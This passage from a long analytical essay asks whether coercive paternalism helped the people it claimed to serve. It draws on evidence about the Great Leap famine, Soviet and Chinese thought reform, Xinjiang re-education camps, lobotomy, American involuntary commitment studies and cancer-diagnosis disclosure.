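China's Communists knew of the Soviet famine and still caused a larger one. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged the country's farm co-operatives into about 26,000 communes. It promised plenty within a few years, opened communal dining halls, and moved millions of farmers from the fields to build dams and run backyard steel furnaces. Local officials competed to report record crops, and the government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes when the true figure was about 200 million.

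The harvest then fell by about 15 percent in 1959, and again in 1960. In 1959 the state collected nearly 40 percent of the crop, though it later sold some back to villages, and it exported about four million tonnes. When deliveries fell short, many officials concluded that peasants were hiding food, and Guangdong province ran a campaign to find it. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the Leap's failures. Mao dismissed him and began a purge of "right opportunists". After that, officials who reported hunger risked their careers or worse.

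The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that rural death rates in the famine years were higher in places that produced more grain per person, a pattern that appeared in no other period. They also calculated that villages as a whole kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if everyone had shared it evenly.

Their explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance, based on its expected harvest, and took a larger share from productive regions. In a hypothetical example, two regions each need 100 units of grain to live on. The state expects the richer one to harvest 200 and the poorer one 120, so it sets quotas of 100 and 20. Both harvests then come in 15 percent below expectations, at 170 and 102. If the quotas do not change, the richer region keeps 70 units and the poorer one 82, so more people die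 in the region that grew more grain.

The government fixed quotas in advance because villages that could lower their quota by reporting a bad harvest would all report one. Planners relied on past output instead, and they were slow to gather and act on anything newer. Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that the rigid quotas account for a third or more of the famine's deaths. Exaggerated reports made matters worse, but the same system would have starved the best farming regions after a bad enough harvest even if officials had been honest.

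The economist Justin Yifu Lin explained the fall in the harvest differently. Before 1958, he argued, hard-working families could threaten to leave a co-operative if others shirked, and compulsory communes removed that threat. Other economists doubt that leaving was ever easy, so his explanation is less secure than the evidence on quotas.

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, with many near 30 million. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng arrived at 36 million after years in provincial archives, and the historian Frank Dikötter argues for at least 45 million. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many people would have died in normal years. Even the lowest figure makes it one of the deadliest famines on record.

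### Did the achievements need the coercion?

These governments also did much of what they had promised. The share of people aged 9 to 49 who could read rose from 28 percent in the Russian Empire's 1897 census to 87 percent in the Soviet Union in 1939. Life expectancy there rose from the low thirties at the end of the nineteenth century to close to the American level by 1960. Soviet steel output grew from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940. In China, life expectancy rose from between 35 and 40 years in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, despite the famine. Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues (2015) call this one of the fastest sustained increases ever recorded.

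India is the usual comparison for China, since both were huge, poor and mostly illiterate around 1950. By the early 1980s about two thirds of Chinese adults could read, compared with two fifths of Indian adults, and Chinese people lived about eleven years longer. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated in 1989 that India's higher death rate in normal years led to as many extra deaths every eight years or so as China's entire famine. Anyone who blames Mao's government for the famine should also credit it with the lives saved by China's lower death rate in normal years.

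But other elected governments did better than India's. Sri Lanka had held elections under universal suffrage since 1931. By 1980 its life expectancy was about 68, slightly higher than China's, and well over four fifths of adults could read. The Indian state of Kerala had similar results. Its Communists first took office in 1957 by winning an election, and in later decades they repeatedly lost power at the polls and won it back. They pursued schools, clinics and land reform without any power to stop people voting against them.

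The way China reduced deaths supports the same conclusion. Babiarz and colleagues linked more than half of the fall in child mortality to rising school enrolment and public health campaigns. Some campaigns conscripted labour, but most villagers had no reason to resist vaccines or schools. The communes did help, because they paid for village health workers, and rural health cover collapsed when the government broke up the communes around 1980. That is a good argument for funding clinics collectively, but it doesn't justify forbidding people to leave or taking grain from the hungry.

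Stalin's defenders have their strongest case in industry, arguing that without forced growth the Soviet Union would have lost to Germany after 1941. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Farm to Factory* (2003), rates Soviet growth highly but finds that collectivisation added little to it. In his simulations, heavy state investment combined with the private peasant farming of the 1920s would have produced nearly as much industry by 1940. Anton Cheremukhin and colleagues (2013) judge Stalin's policies more harshly. They estimate that, compared with a continuation of tsarist trends, the policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 percent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16 percent afterwards. For someone starting out in 1928, the loss and the gain roughly cancelled out, before counting anyone the state killed or imprisoned. Such estimates depend heavily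 on guesses about how Russia would have developed otherwise, but neither study finds much benefit from collectivisation.

In the late 1970s, villages in China began dividing collective land among households again, at first illegally in some places, and the government then allowed it everywhere. This was close to a direct test of collective farming. Grain output rose by about a third between 1978 and 1984. Better prices and more fertiliser explain part of the increase, but Lin attributes nearly half of the growth in crop output over those years to the return of household farming, which many peasants had wanted to keep.

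## Could states change what people wanted?

Communist governments meant to change people's wishes as well as their behaviour, but after twenty years in communes many Chinese peasants still wanted to farm for themselves. Ordinary coercion, such as fining drivers for not wearing seat belts, leaves people's wishes as they were. They can still complain, and their complaints are evidence of what they want. But if a state succeeds in changing people's wishes, it no longer has to override them. A vanguard party could train workers to want what it had said they really wanted, and then point to them as proof that it had been right.

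### The New Soviet Man

The Bolsheviks expected socialism to produce a new kind of person who would be disciplined, unselfish and devoted to common work. Trotsky predicted in *Literature and Revolution* (1924) that the average human being would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. In 1932 Stalin called writers "engineers of human souls". The party wrote the ideal into its 1961 programme as a moral code of twelve principles, including conscientious labour for the good of society.

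Schools taught a single official view of history and politics, and youth organisations took up much of children's time outside lessons. Most children became Pioneers at about nine or ten, and from 14 they could join the Komsomol, the party's youth league. Much of the method came from Anton Makarenko, who ran colonies for homeless and delinquent children in Ukraine in the 1920s and 1930s. He preferred to influence children through the group. If one boy misbehaved, Makarenko might reprimand the boy's whole detachment and leave its members to deal with him. Workplaces used similar pressure. Brigades competed for banners and bonuses, and "comrades' courts" of fellow workers could reprimand or fine a colleague for drinking or missing shifts.

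In the 1960s the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner asked Soviet and American 12-year-olds whether they would join friends in misbehaving. The Soviet children were less willing than the American ones. When he told the children that their classmates would see their answers, the Soviet children became even less willing and the Americans more willing. The collective evidently influenced what children said they would do, but a child who behaves well because classmates are watching may not want anything different.

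Soviet citizens who stayed in the West after the Second World War provide better evidence of changed wishes. Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer reported in *The Soviet Citizen* (1959) that most of these refugees, who had good reason to dislike the regime, still wanted the state to own heavy industry and provide free schooling and medical care. They also wanted to get rid of the collective farms.

### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

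China's Communists tried to change adults much faster, through a programme they called thought reform and Western newspapers called brainwashing. The party officially justified it as a kind of medical treatment. In 1942 Mao compared correcting a person's errors to removing an appendix to save a patient. Party theorists held that everyone who had lived in the old society carried "ideological poisons", so nobody could claim to be healthy.

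Two interview studies describe how thought reform worked. Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) draws on interviews with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. Most of the Westerners were missionaries who had just left Chinese prisons. *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), by Schein, Schneier and Barker, is based partly on interviews with 15 former prisoners three to five years after their release. This sample was not representative, because the interviewees were chosen for having experienced the full force of the programme.

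In prison, the process began with an attack on the prisoner's identity. Interrogators told Charles Vincent, a French physician who had practised in China for twenty years, that he was a spy using medicine as a cover. Guards put him in chains, and cellmates trying to prove their own progress joined in denouncing him. Since everyone treated his guilt as settled, he began to feel guilty without knowing what he had done. Officials also made prisoners denounce friends and colleagues. This gave the prisoners a reason to believe the accusations, because if they were false, the prisoners had betrayed people for nothing.

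Some prisoners hallucinated or tried to kill themselves. When a prisoner was close to breaking, officials often turned kind. On Christmas Day, judges called in one priest, offered him tea and cigarettes, and apologised for his treatment. They promised to close his case if he made a really good confession. Lifton writes that a prisoner at this stage could become a "grateful partner in his own reform".

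Prisoners' early confessions were often invented, and officials rejected them. Prisoners then confessed everything they could think of, and learned to redescribe real events from "the people's standpoint", so that a casual remark about approaching Communist troops became espionage. Group study used values the prisoners already held to extend their guilt to their whole lives. An instructor asked one priest whether he believed in serving others, and then who had made his bed at the mission, which had been a servant's job. As prisoners made progress, their conditions improved and officials began to treat them as people again. Officials usually released them soon after a final confession, which might be only a few lines long.

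Schein and colleagues divided the process into three stages. Unfreezing upsets the balance of pressures that holds a belief in place, until the person feels a need to change. In the changing stage, other people supply a new way of seeing things. Refreezing happens when the new belief fits the rest of the person's personality and the people around them approve of it. Cellmates were central to the first two stages, and some prisoners found solitary confinement a relief. But a prison could do little about refreezing once it had sent a foreigner home.

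When they were released, some prisoners praised their captors and said they had deserved their sentences. Three or four years later, Lifton counted one successful convert among his 25 Westerners. Most of the others judged Communism more harshly than they had before their arrest, although many still felt fear and guilt, and some thought the ordeal had made them stronger or more sensitive to other people. Schein and colleagues found lasting changes in a few of their subjects, who worried more about selfishness and were more critical of the United States. None had transferred their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists. They had all returned to societies that rewarded them for recanting, so we can't tell from their later views whether the new beliefs would have survived in China.

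Lifton's Chinese subjects are no better a guide to that, since all 15 had left the country. Events in 1957 are more informative. In 1956 the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, had cited figures on 141 college teachers to say that the "progressive" share had risen from 18 to 41 percent in six years. Mao then invited intellectuals to criticise the party in the Hundred Flowers campaign. For about a month they attacked its privileges, its control of the press and thought reform itself, which one Peking University professor called "rather repulsive". Students covered a "Democratic Wall" with protests, although two who took part told Lifton that almost 90 percent of students belonged to the Communist youth organisation.

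The leaders seem to have been surprised. They ended the experiment, forced the critics to recant and announced that intellectuals needed more thought reform. Lifton could not tell what share of intellectuals agreed with the critics, but he suspected that each new round of reform produced more resentment and fewer real conversions.

### What surveys found

By 1990 people in Moscow could answer a stranger's questions fairly freely. That May, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov telephoned random samples of a few hundred people each in Moscow and New York and asked them identical questions, reporting the results in *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets* (1991). About two thirds of respondents in each city said it was unfair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday, when demand is high. Respondents in the two cities also differed little in their concern about inequality, their belief in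 material rewards for hard work and their understanding of how markets work. Muscovites were somewhat cooler towards business and less inclined to settle personal problems with money.

Two cities differ in many ways besides their economic systems, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of seventy years of Soviet schooling. Still, if the state had created a new kind of person, Muscovites would probably have stood out more. Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1992) then asked whether attitudes or circumstances set people in ex-communist countries apart. If it was attitudes, they wrote, reformers might have to wait, as Moses did, for a generation to die. They found more evidence for circumstances, such as people's expectation that the government would interfere with their plans. Boycko and Shiller repeated the original survey 25 years later for *Popular Attitudes towards Markets and Democracy*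 (2016). Most of the differences they found, between countries and over time, were neither large nor significant.

Germany is a better comparison, because the border between the occupation zones divided one country for reasons unrelated to its inhabitants' opinions. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, the economists Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private initiative should provide for people who are old, sick or unemployed. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after the economists adjusted for what each group stood to gain. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was also closing, and the economists estimated that it would disappear in one or two generations.

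That estimate may have been optimistic. According to *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans did 27 years after reunification, and the gap was closing more slowly than before. Parents also seem to have passed the preference on to children born after the regime fell.

The division of Germany was not a perfect experiment, however. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann pointed out in 2020 that the future East Germany already had a larger working class and lower church attendance before the war, and that roughly a fifth of its people left before the Berlin Wall went up. People who disliked a powerful state were probably more likely to leave, which could explain part of the gap but doesn't easily explain why it later narrowed. The surveys also don't show that propaganda caused the gap. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular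 Preferences*, a summary of the research, notes that people may simply have got used to a state that did a great deal for them.

A study from China isolates the effect of teaching more cleanly. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new school textbooks at different times across provinces, with the stated aim of shaping students' political views. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those from the same province who had started high school just before and just after the change. To allow for ordinary differences between age groups, it also used data on students from provinces where the books had not yet changed. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, were more sceptical of free markets and thought better of China's political system. Evidence that they behaved differently was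 mixed.

Some of these students may have learned which answers to give without believing them. They also had to be unusually good at absorbing textbooks to get into Peking University, and they took the survey only a few years after leaving school.

The three sets of results are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. Muscovites had learned about prices and incentives from a lifetime of queues, jobs and black markets, and lessons about selflessness had to compete with that experience. East Germans had lived with a state that guaranteed jobs and pensions, so their experience supported much of what their teachers said about the state's duties. The Chinese students were judging institutions that few of them had dealt with directly, so a textbook could influence them more. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tested it.

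People who adopted the attitudes their rulers taught were also not necessarily loyal to those rulers. In March 1990, in their first free election, East Germans voted heavily for parties that promised rapid reunification. Many of them continued to want an active state for decades, but not one run by the old ruling party.

### Re-education in Xinjiang

From about 2017 China held very large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people in re-education camps in Xinjiang, in the country's north-west. Outside researchers have often estimated the number at around a million, and China has published no total. The government calls the camps vocational education and training centres, and says they taught Mandarin, law and job skills and countered terrorism by "deradicalising" people influenced by extremism. The fear of terrorism had a real basis, since attackers had killed dozens of people, including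 31 at a railway station in Kunming in 2014. But Xinjiang's rules also listed veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism. In a 2017 recording, a Communist youth organisation said that people chosen for re-education had caught an ideological illness and needed hospital treatment, much as Mao had argued in 1942.

The UN human rights office asked for unrestricted access to Xinjiang in 2018 and had made no progress three years later, according to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*. Its assessment, OHCHR (2022), therefore relied on official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the detention facilities. None described being free to leave. The office concluded that China had committed "serious human rights violations" and that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It also found the allegations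 of torture and forced medical treatment credible, according to UN News' *UN report finds it 'reasonable to conclude' forced labour present in Xinjiang* (2022).

China replied that the assessment was based on lies invented by hostile forces. It said the centres were lawful schools, every trainee had graduated by the end of 2019, and there had been no terrorist attack in Xinjiang since 2016. The UN office could not confirm that everyone had been released, and in 2024 it said many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in place.

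### Approval that the state has produced

On official tours of the centres in 2019, trainees told foreign reporters that extremism had infected their thinking and that the training had helped them. Suppose they were sincere. Their gratitude would support the government's case only if trainees were more likely to feel it after a programme that had helped them than after one that had harmed them. What matters is the ratio of two probabilities:

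P(approval | the programme helped) / P(approval | the programme harmed)

If staff keep working on people until they approve, the probability of approval approaches one whether or not the programme was good for them, so their approval is almost no evidence that it was. This is true even when people aren't approving out of fear, because a perfectly effective programme would produce sincere approval of whatever it taught, even if it had taught the opposite.

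One objection is that this reasoning would discredit everyone's approval of anything, because all preferences have a history. All education changes what people value. Adults who are glad they learned to read owe that attitude partly to their teachers, and West Germans' liking for markets also came from somewhere. But some upbringings leave people more room to reach a different judgment. People's approval is meaningful evidence if they have heard the opposing case, can compare other ways of living and lose nothing by objecting, because they might well have come to disapprove. It is stronger evidence if it lasts after their teachers have lost power. Most of the released prisoners' praise for their captors did not last.

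Criticism is easier to interpret than approval. A programme designed to produce approval makes complaints less likely whether it helps or harms people, so complaints that appear anyway deserve extra weight. Mao could have learned more from the students who posted protests in 1957 than from any number of teachers his officials had classed as progressive.

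## Did psychiatric and medical coercion help patients?

Doctors who override patients often have better reason to think they know more than the people they overrule than colonial officials or party leaders had. They have studied the illness, and some illnesses impair a person's judgement. They can also test a treatment by comparing patients who received it with similar patients who did not. But for much of the twentieth century, psychiatrists confined people for years, and sometimes had surgeons operate on their brains, without making that comparison.

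American asylums were meant to rescue mentally ill people from jails and poorhouses. In the early 1840s the campaigner Dorothea Dix toured these places in Massachusetts and found some of them in cages and chains. She persuaded state legislatures to build hospitals, including one in New Jersey that opened in 1848. Reformers expected kind treatment, regular work and quiet surroundings to cure many patients. But legislatures did not pay for enough staff, and towns sent the hospitals people who were unlikely to recover, including many old people with dementia. By 1955 about 559,000 people lived in state mental hospitals. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026), a review of American commitment law, describes the hospitals of that period as overcrowded and underfunded. In most states doctors could confine someone who posed no danger to anybody if they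 thought the person needed treatment.

### Lobotomy

Overcrowded wards and a lack of effective drugs made psychiatrists willing to try drastic treatments. According to *From lobotomy to connectomics*, they were already putting patients into insulin comas. In 1936 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz announced an operation that destroyed tissue in the frontal lobes, at first with injections of alcohol and later with a cutting instrument. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) gives his results for the first 20 patients: 35 percent lost their symptoms completely, 35 percent improved mildly and 30 percent did not improve.

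Moniz presented these results less than four months after the first operation. He relied on his own team's assessments and had no comparison group. José Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who had supplied many of the patients, thought the operation had damaged their personalities and stopped sending them. Moniz nevertheless called it "a simple operation, always safe" in 1937. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* points out that he cited no adverse events.

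The American neurologist Walter Freeman and the surgeon James Watts performed their first lobotomy later in 1936, on Alice Hammatt, a woman with depression. She tried to back out when she learned they would shave her head. They promised to spare her curls, shaved them anyway, and reported that afterwards she no longer cared. Six days after the operation she was agitated and disoriented and had trouble with language, but they still counted it as a success. Her indifference was no evidence that they had been right to ignore her objection, because an operation that dulls people's feelings also makes them less likely to object.

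In 1946 Freeman began using a quicker method, pushing an instrument like an ice pick through the eye socket into the brain. He could do this in minutes without a surgeon, and he toured state hospitals teaching it. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* says doctors came to use lobotomy indiscriminately, partly to relieve overcrowding. American doctors probably performed between 40,000 and 50,000 lobotomies, and Freeman was involved in about 3,500 of them. Surgeons in England and Wales operated on more than 10,000 people between 1942 and 1954.

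Freeman mainly judged success by whether patients could live outside hospital. His follow-up of 3,000 patients, *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956*, reported that about 70 percent of those with schizophrenia and 90 percent of those with neuroses were living outside hospital five to ten years after a prefrontal lobotomy. The rate was twice as high among private patients as among state hospital patients, which suggests that it depended heavily on how ill patients had been and whether their families could take them in. A patient who had become passive and childlike could count as a success if a relative was willing to care for them.

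*A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients* compared lobotomized patients with others who qualified for the operation but whose families had refused permission. Only 3 percent of the control patients improved significantly in two years, and the lobotomized patients did better. This is evidence of some benefit, although families who refused may have differed from those who agreed. The control patients avoided surgery because their families refused, not because they themselves did. About 2 to 3 percent of patients died from the operation, and 10 to 15 percent developed seizures.

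Other results were worse. In *Disappointing Results with Bilateral Prefrontal Lobotomy in Chronic Schizophrenia*, two of 11 patients improved slightly and one deteriorated. *Prefrontal Lobotomy and Transorbital Leucotomy*, which covered 175 patients, reported many failures, frequent relapses and no valid way to predict who would benefit. In 1958 the British psychiatrist A. A. Robin compared lobotomy patients with similar patients who had not had the operation and found little sign that it had helped. Lobotomy probably calmed some very distressed people and allowed some of them to go home. But doctors could not tell in advance which patients it would help, or undo the damage it did to others.

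By then Moniz had shared the 1949 Nobel Prize in medicine "for his discovery of the therapeutic value of leucotomy in certain psychoses", as the Nobel Foundation's *Egas Moniz* records. The Nobel Prize Museum's *Controversial Nobel Prizes in History* says the award gave the technique status. In Sweden, where surgeons operated on thousands of people, the practice peaked around 1950 and continued until the mid-1960s.

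Lobotomy declined mostly because psychiatrists found an easier way to calm patients. *The Legacy of Egas Moniz* links the decline to chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic drug, which reached American hospitals in 1954. The Soviet Union had banned the operation in 1950. Freeman kept performing lobotomies until 1967, when a patient died of a brain haemorrhage and the hospital withdrew his right to operate.

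### What the courts required

In the 1970s American judges began to ask whether hospitals were providing the treatment that was supposed to justify confinement. Bryce Hospital in Alabama, the subject of *Wyatt v. Stickney*, had about 5,000 patients and only three doctors with some psychiatric training in its treatment programmes. In 1971 Judge Frank Johnson ruled that people confined for treatment had a constitutional right to receive it. He wrote that a state could not take away someone's liberty "upon the altruistic theory that the confinement is for humane therapeutic reasons" and then fail to treat them. The next year he set minimum standards for staffing and living conditions.

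Kenneth Donaldson spent nearly 15 years in a Florida hospital, repeatedly asking to leave, while friends offered to look after him. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state may not simply confine people who are not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with help from willing family or friends. The Court left open whether a state could confine a harmless person to treat them, although *The Pendulum Swings* interprets the ruling as requiring that anyone committed be dangerous.

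In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court required states to justify commitment with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not, but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A federal court in Wisconsin had required the criminal standard in 1972. The Supreme Court declined to go that far, partly because it doubted that psychiatric diagnosis was certain enough for a state ever to meet that standard, though such uncertainty could also be a reason to make it harder to confine someone.

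### What did closing the hospitals cost?

Fewer than 200,000 people remained in state hospitals by the end of 1975, so the Supreme Court's decisions cannot explain most of the decline. New drugs contributed to the decline, as did Medicaid. From 1965 this federal programme paid for poor people's care in nursing homes but not for most adults in mental hospitals, so states could save money by moving patients out. Congress funded community mental health centres in 1963, but many lacked the money and staff to help people with severe illnesses. States closed 84 percent of their hospital beds between 1970 and 2018, according to *The Pendulum Swings*.

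Some people who would once have lived in hospitals went to prison. The economists Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll estimated in 2013 that hospital closures explained 4 to 7 percent of the growth in the prison population between 1980 and 2000. They found no such effect from the closures of the 1950s and 1960s. *The Pendulum Swings* calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out local jails, where many inmates are mentally ill. Even so, most of the growth in imprisonment must have had other causes, such as harsher sentencing.

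The effect on homelessness is harder to measure. Homelessness became far more visible in the early 1980s, long after most patients had left hospital, and cities were losing cheap rooms at the same time. The sociologist Christopher Jencks argued in *The Homeless* (1994) that the early discharges did little harm, because hospitals mostly released people who had somewhere to go, but that later discharges put severely ill people on the streets. Lisa Davis and colleagues similarly suggested in 2012 that the closure of long-term hospitals harmed people with the most serious illnesses but benefited those with milder illnesses, who could use community services.

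These harms count against the way states closed the hospitals, but they do not show that confinement had been good for the patients. Neglect was a poor alternative to coercion here, as it was in the underfunded day schools on Canadian reserves. Offering people a home seems to work better. At *Mental Health Care and Its Impacts* (2026), an American Economic Association conference session, Sydney Costantini presented a study of nearly 300,000 homeless veterans with mental illness. Permanent subsidised housing, provided immediately and without conditions, reduced deaths over three years by 4.6 percentage points. Short-term housing combined with treatment had no long-term effect on health.

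### Judgement calls in Allegheny County

It is hard to test whether confinement helps, because doctors confine the patients who worry them most and researchers cannot ethically confine people at random. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, found a way to test this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Police officers, relatives and others there can start the process of taking someone to an emergency department if they think mental illness has made that person dangerous. One physician, who need not be a psychiatrist, then decides whether to hospitalise the person for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay. The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Physicians hospitalised 78 percent of them.

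Which physician a patient saw was largely a matter of chance. Staff ranked arriving patients by urgency, and a physician who became free took the next one on the list. The 424 physicians differed greatly in strictness. One hospitalised only 11 percent of patients, while 46 hospitalised everyone they evaluated. Emanuel and colleagues measured each physician's strictness from that physician's other cases, and compared physicians who worked in the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day. If chance decided who saw whom, the strict physicians' patients were no sicker on average than the lenient physicians' patients. The effect of hospitalisation is then a ratio:

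effect = (difference in outcomes between the two groups of patients) / (difference in their hospitalisation rates)

Suppose strict and lenient physicians each see 1,000 similar patients, and the strict ones hospitalise 900 while the lenient ones hospitalise 700. If prosecutors later charge five more of the strict physicians' patients with violent crimes, those five extra charges must come from the 200 extra hospitalisations. Hospitalisation therefore raised the chance of a charge among those 200 patients by 5/200, or 2.5 percentage points.

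Within three months of the evaluation, hospitalisation raised the share of patients charged with a violent crime by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 3.3 percent, and the share who died by suicide or overdose by 1.0 point, from a base of 1.1 percent. Commitment exists to prevent these outcomes, but both risks nearly doubled. The margins of error are wide, at roughly 0.4 to 4.8 points for charges and 0.2 to 1.8 points for deaths.

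Hospitalisation may have done harm by disrupting people's lives. Just over half of the people evaluated had worked in the previous year, and few could have warned an employer before missing several days of work. Hospitalisation cut earnings by about $1,100 in the following quarter. It also seems to have led some people to use homeless shelters for the first time, though that evidence is weaker. Emanuel and colleagues found no evidence that it led people to use more outpatient care or collect more of their medication.

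All these results concern judgement calls, the patients whom some physicians would hospitalise and others would release, who made up about 43 percent of the people evaluated. The study cannot show whether hospitalisation helped or harmed clear-cut patients, such as a man in a violent psychosis whom any physician might hospitalise. Strict and lenient physicians treat these patients alike, so their outcomes cancel out when researchers subtract one group from the other. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* warns against concluding that all commitments do more harm than good. Welle said in MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) that scrapping the system would be a "tragic conclusion", but that the county should commit fewer people in the grey area.

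The result also may not hold in places that hospitalise a smaller share of people, because the patients whose cases are judgement calls there would be sicker and might benefit more.

### Do the objections hold up?

The writer Freddie deBoer, who credits forced treatment with saving his own life, called for the study's retraction in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. His main complaint is that the hospitalised patients were sicker to begin with, and they were. Among patients with diagnostic records, 45 percent of those hospitalised had a serious mental illness, against 29 percent of those released. But the study compared the patients of strict and lenient physicians, not hospitalised and released patients. The strict and lenient physicians' patients did not differ detectably in age, past emergency visits, the reason for the evaluation or other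 recorded traits. DeBoer also describes the judgement calls as cases on which two doctors had disagreed, but one physician decided each case, and nobody can say which individual patients were judgement calls.

He has a stronger case when he doubts that chance alone matched patients with physicians. Emanuel and colleagues left out repeat patients, children and older people because hospitals sometimes choose a physician for them. But physicians could still have chosen some patients informally. A hospital worker who commented on deBoer's post described emergency doctors elsewhere who sought out or avoided psychiatric cases. If strict physicians in Pittsburgh picked patients who seemed more dangerous in ways that nobody recorded, the study would overstate the harm.

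DeBoer also argues that physicians affect patients in ways other than hospitalising them. This matters little for patients who go to hospital, because different doctors treat them there and decide whether to seek a longer stay. It matters more for those who go home, because a physician who often releases people may also be better at calming them or arranging help. The researchers found no difference in later use of outpatient care, which only partly answers this objection.

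His next objection is that a physician can be strict about suicidal patients and lenient about aggressive ones, so a single measure of strictness mixes different decisions. Physicians who were stricter with one type of patient tended to be stricter with others, but the correlation was only moderate. When the researchers measured strictness separately for suicidal and other patients, or for dangerous and other patients, the estimated harms were slightly larger.

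Finally, deBoer points out that deaths and violent charges were rare. Welle replied in Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report* that a sample too small to show an effect would not have produced statistically significant results. This only partly answers the objection, because when outcomes are rare, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. In three of the paper's alternative calculations, the increase in deaths shrank to between 0.5 and 0.7 points and was no longer significant. The finding on charges held up better. It therefore seems likely that hospitalising these patients did some harm, but doubtful that it doubled their risk of death. As of May 2026, the EconPapers index listed *A Danger to Self and Others* only as a staff report.

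### Where commitment law stands

American policy is moving towards more commitment. On 24 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to seek the reversal of court precedents that limit the commitment of mentally ill people who are dangerous, or who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves. Welle told Aftab that he found this disappointing, because governments already know how to solve chronic homelessness by subsidising housing. He added that psychiatric holds are an expensive substitute, since a ten-day hospital stay in Allegheny County can cost as much as six months' rent. Only about 4 percent of the people in his data used a shelter in the year after hospitalisation, so in his data at least, homeless people and committed patients are mostly different groups.

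States write the commitment laws, and several were already widening them. In 2025 New York clarified that people can qualify for commitment if they cannot meet their basic needs for food, shelter or medical care. In 2023 California extended its law to people whose severe addiction leaves them unable to keep themselves safe. The state auditor had reported in 2020 that there was no justification for widening the criteria and that the real problem was a shortage of treatment. People already under commitment waited an average of 345 days for a state hospital bed.

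Commitment rates vary more from place to place than rates of severe illness plausibly could. *The Pendulum Swings* cites 29 emergency detentions per 100,000 people in Connecticut and 966 in Florida. The Italian city of Trieste, known for its community care, commits about 8 per 100,000, according to Aftab. States count detentions differently, but many commitments evidently depend on local law and habit.

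England and Wales are moving the other way. The Mental Health Act 2025 allows detention only if there is a risk of serious harm, and detention for treatment only if the treatment has a reasonable prospect of helping the patient. It will also stop hospitals from detaining people for long-term treatment solely because they are autistic or have a learning disability. The government expects to phase the changes in over about ten years.

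### Telling patients they had cancer

Doctors outside psychiatry once commonly withheld cancer diagnoses from patients, a practice they have since abandoned almost completely. In *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961), the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90 percent of the doctors who answered his survey at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. They feared that the news would destroy hope or lead to suicide. Most said they based this policy on clinical experience, but few had ever tried another, so they had little to compare it with. When William Kelly and Stanley Friesen asked 100 cancer patients in a 1950 survey, 89 said they preferred to know.

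Dennis Novack and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to doctors at a university hospital in Rochester, New York, and published the results in 1979. This time 97 percent of those who replied preferred to tell the patient. Only 264 of 699 doctors replied, but even if all the others had preferred not to tell, more than a third of the 699 would have favoured telling. Better treatments, new rules on informed consent and a changed view of patients' rights probably all contributed to the shift.

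The earlier doctors' fear had some basis. Fang Fang and colleagues (2012) followed more than half a million Swedes after a first cancer diagnosis and found that their suicide rate in the first week was about 12 times that of people without cancer, which amounted to 29 deaths. Doctors in 1961 were withholding the truth from nearly all their patients to protect a very small number, whom they could have tried to identify and support.

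## Did development planners know better than the poor?

Development planners usually know less about the people they decide for than doctors know about their patients, because they plan for millions at once and rarely meet them. After 1945 governments of poor countries moved farmers into new villages, limited how many children couples could have and rewrote economic policy, often with advice and money from abroad. The planners had training in agronomy, demography or economics that most villagers lacked, but they seldom knew much about particular farms and families.

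In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James Scott argued that the most disastrous well-meant schemes combined four conditions. The first was a simplified official picture of society. States need fixed surnames, land registers and standard measures to tax people or vaccinate them, but these records leave out whatever officials have no use for. The second was what Scott called high modernism, a faith that experts could redesign farming, cities and human habits on scientific lines. He thought both fairly harmless where planners had to bargain with organised citizens. They became dangerous when combined with the other two conditions, an authoritarian state able to impose its plans and a society too weakened by war, revolution or colonial rule to resist.

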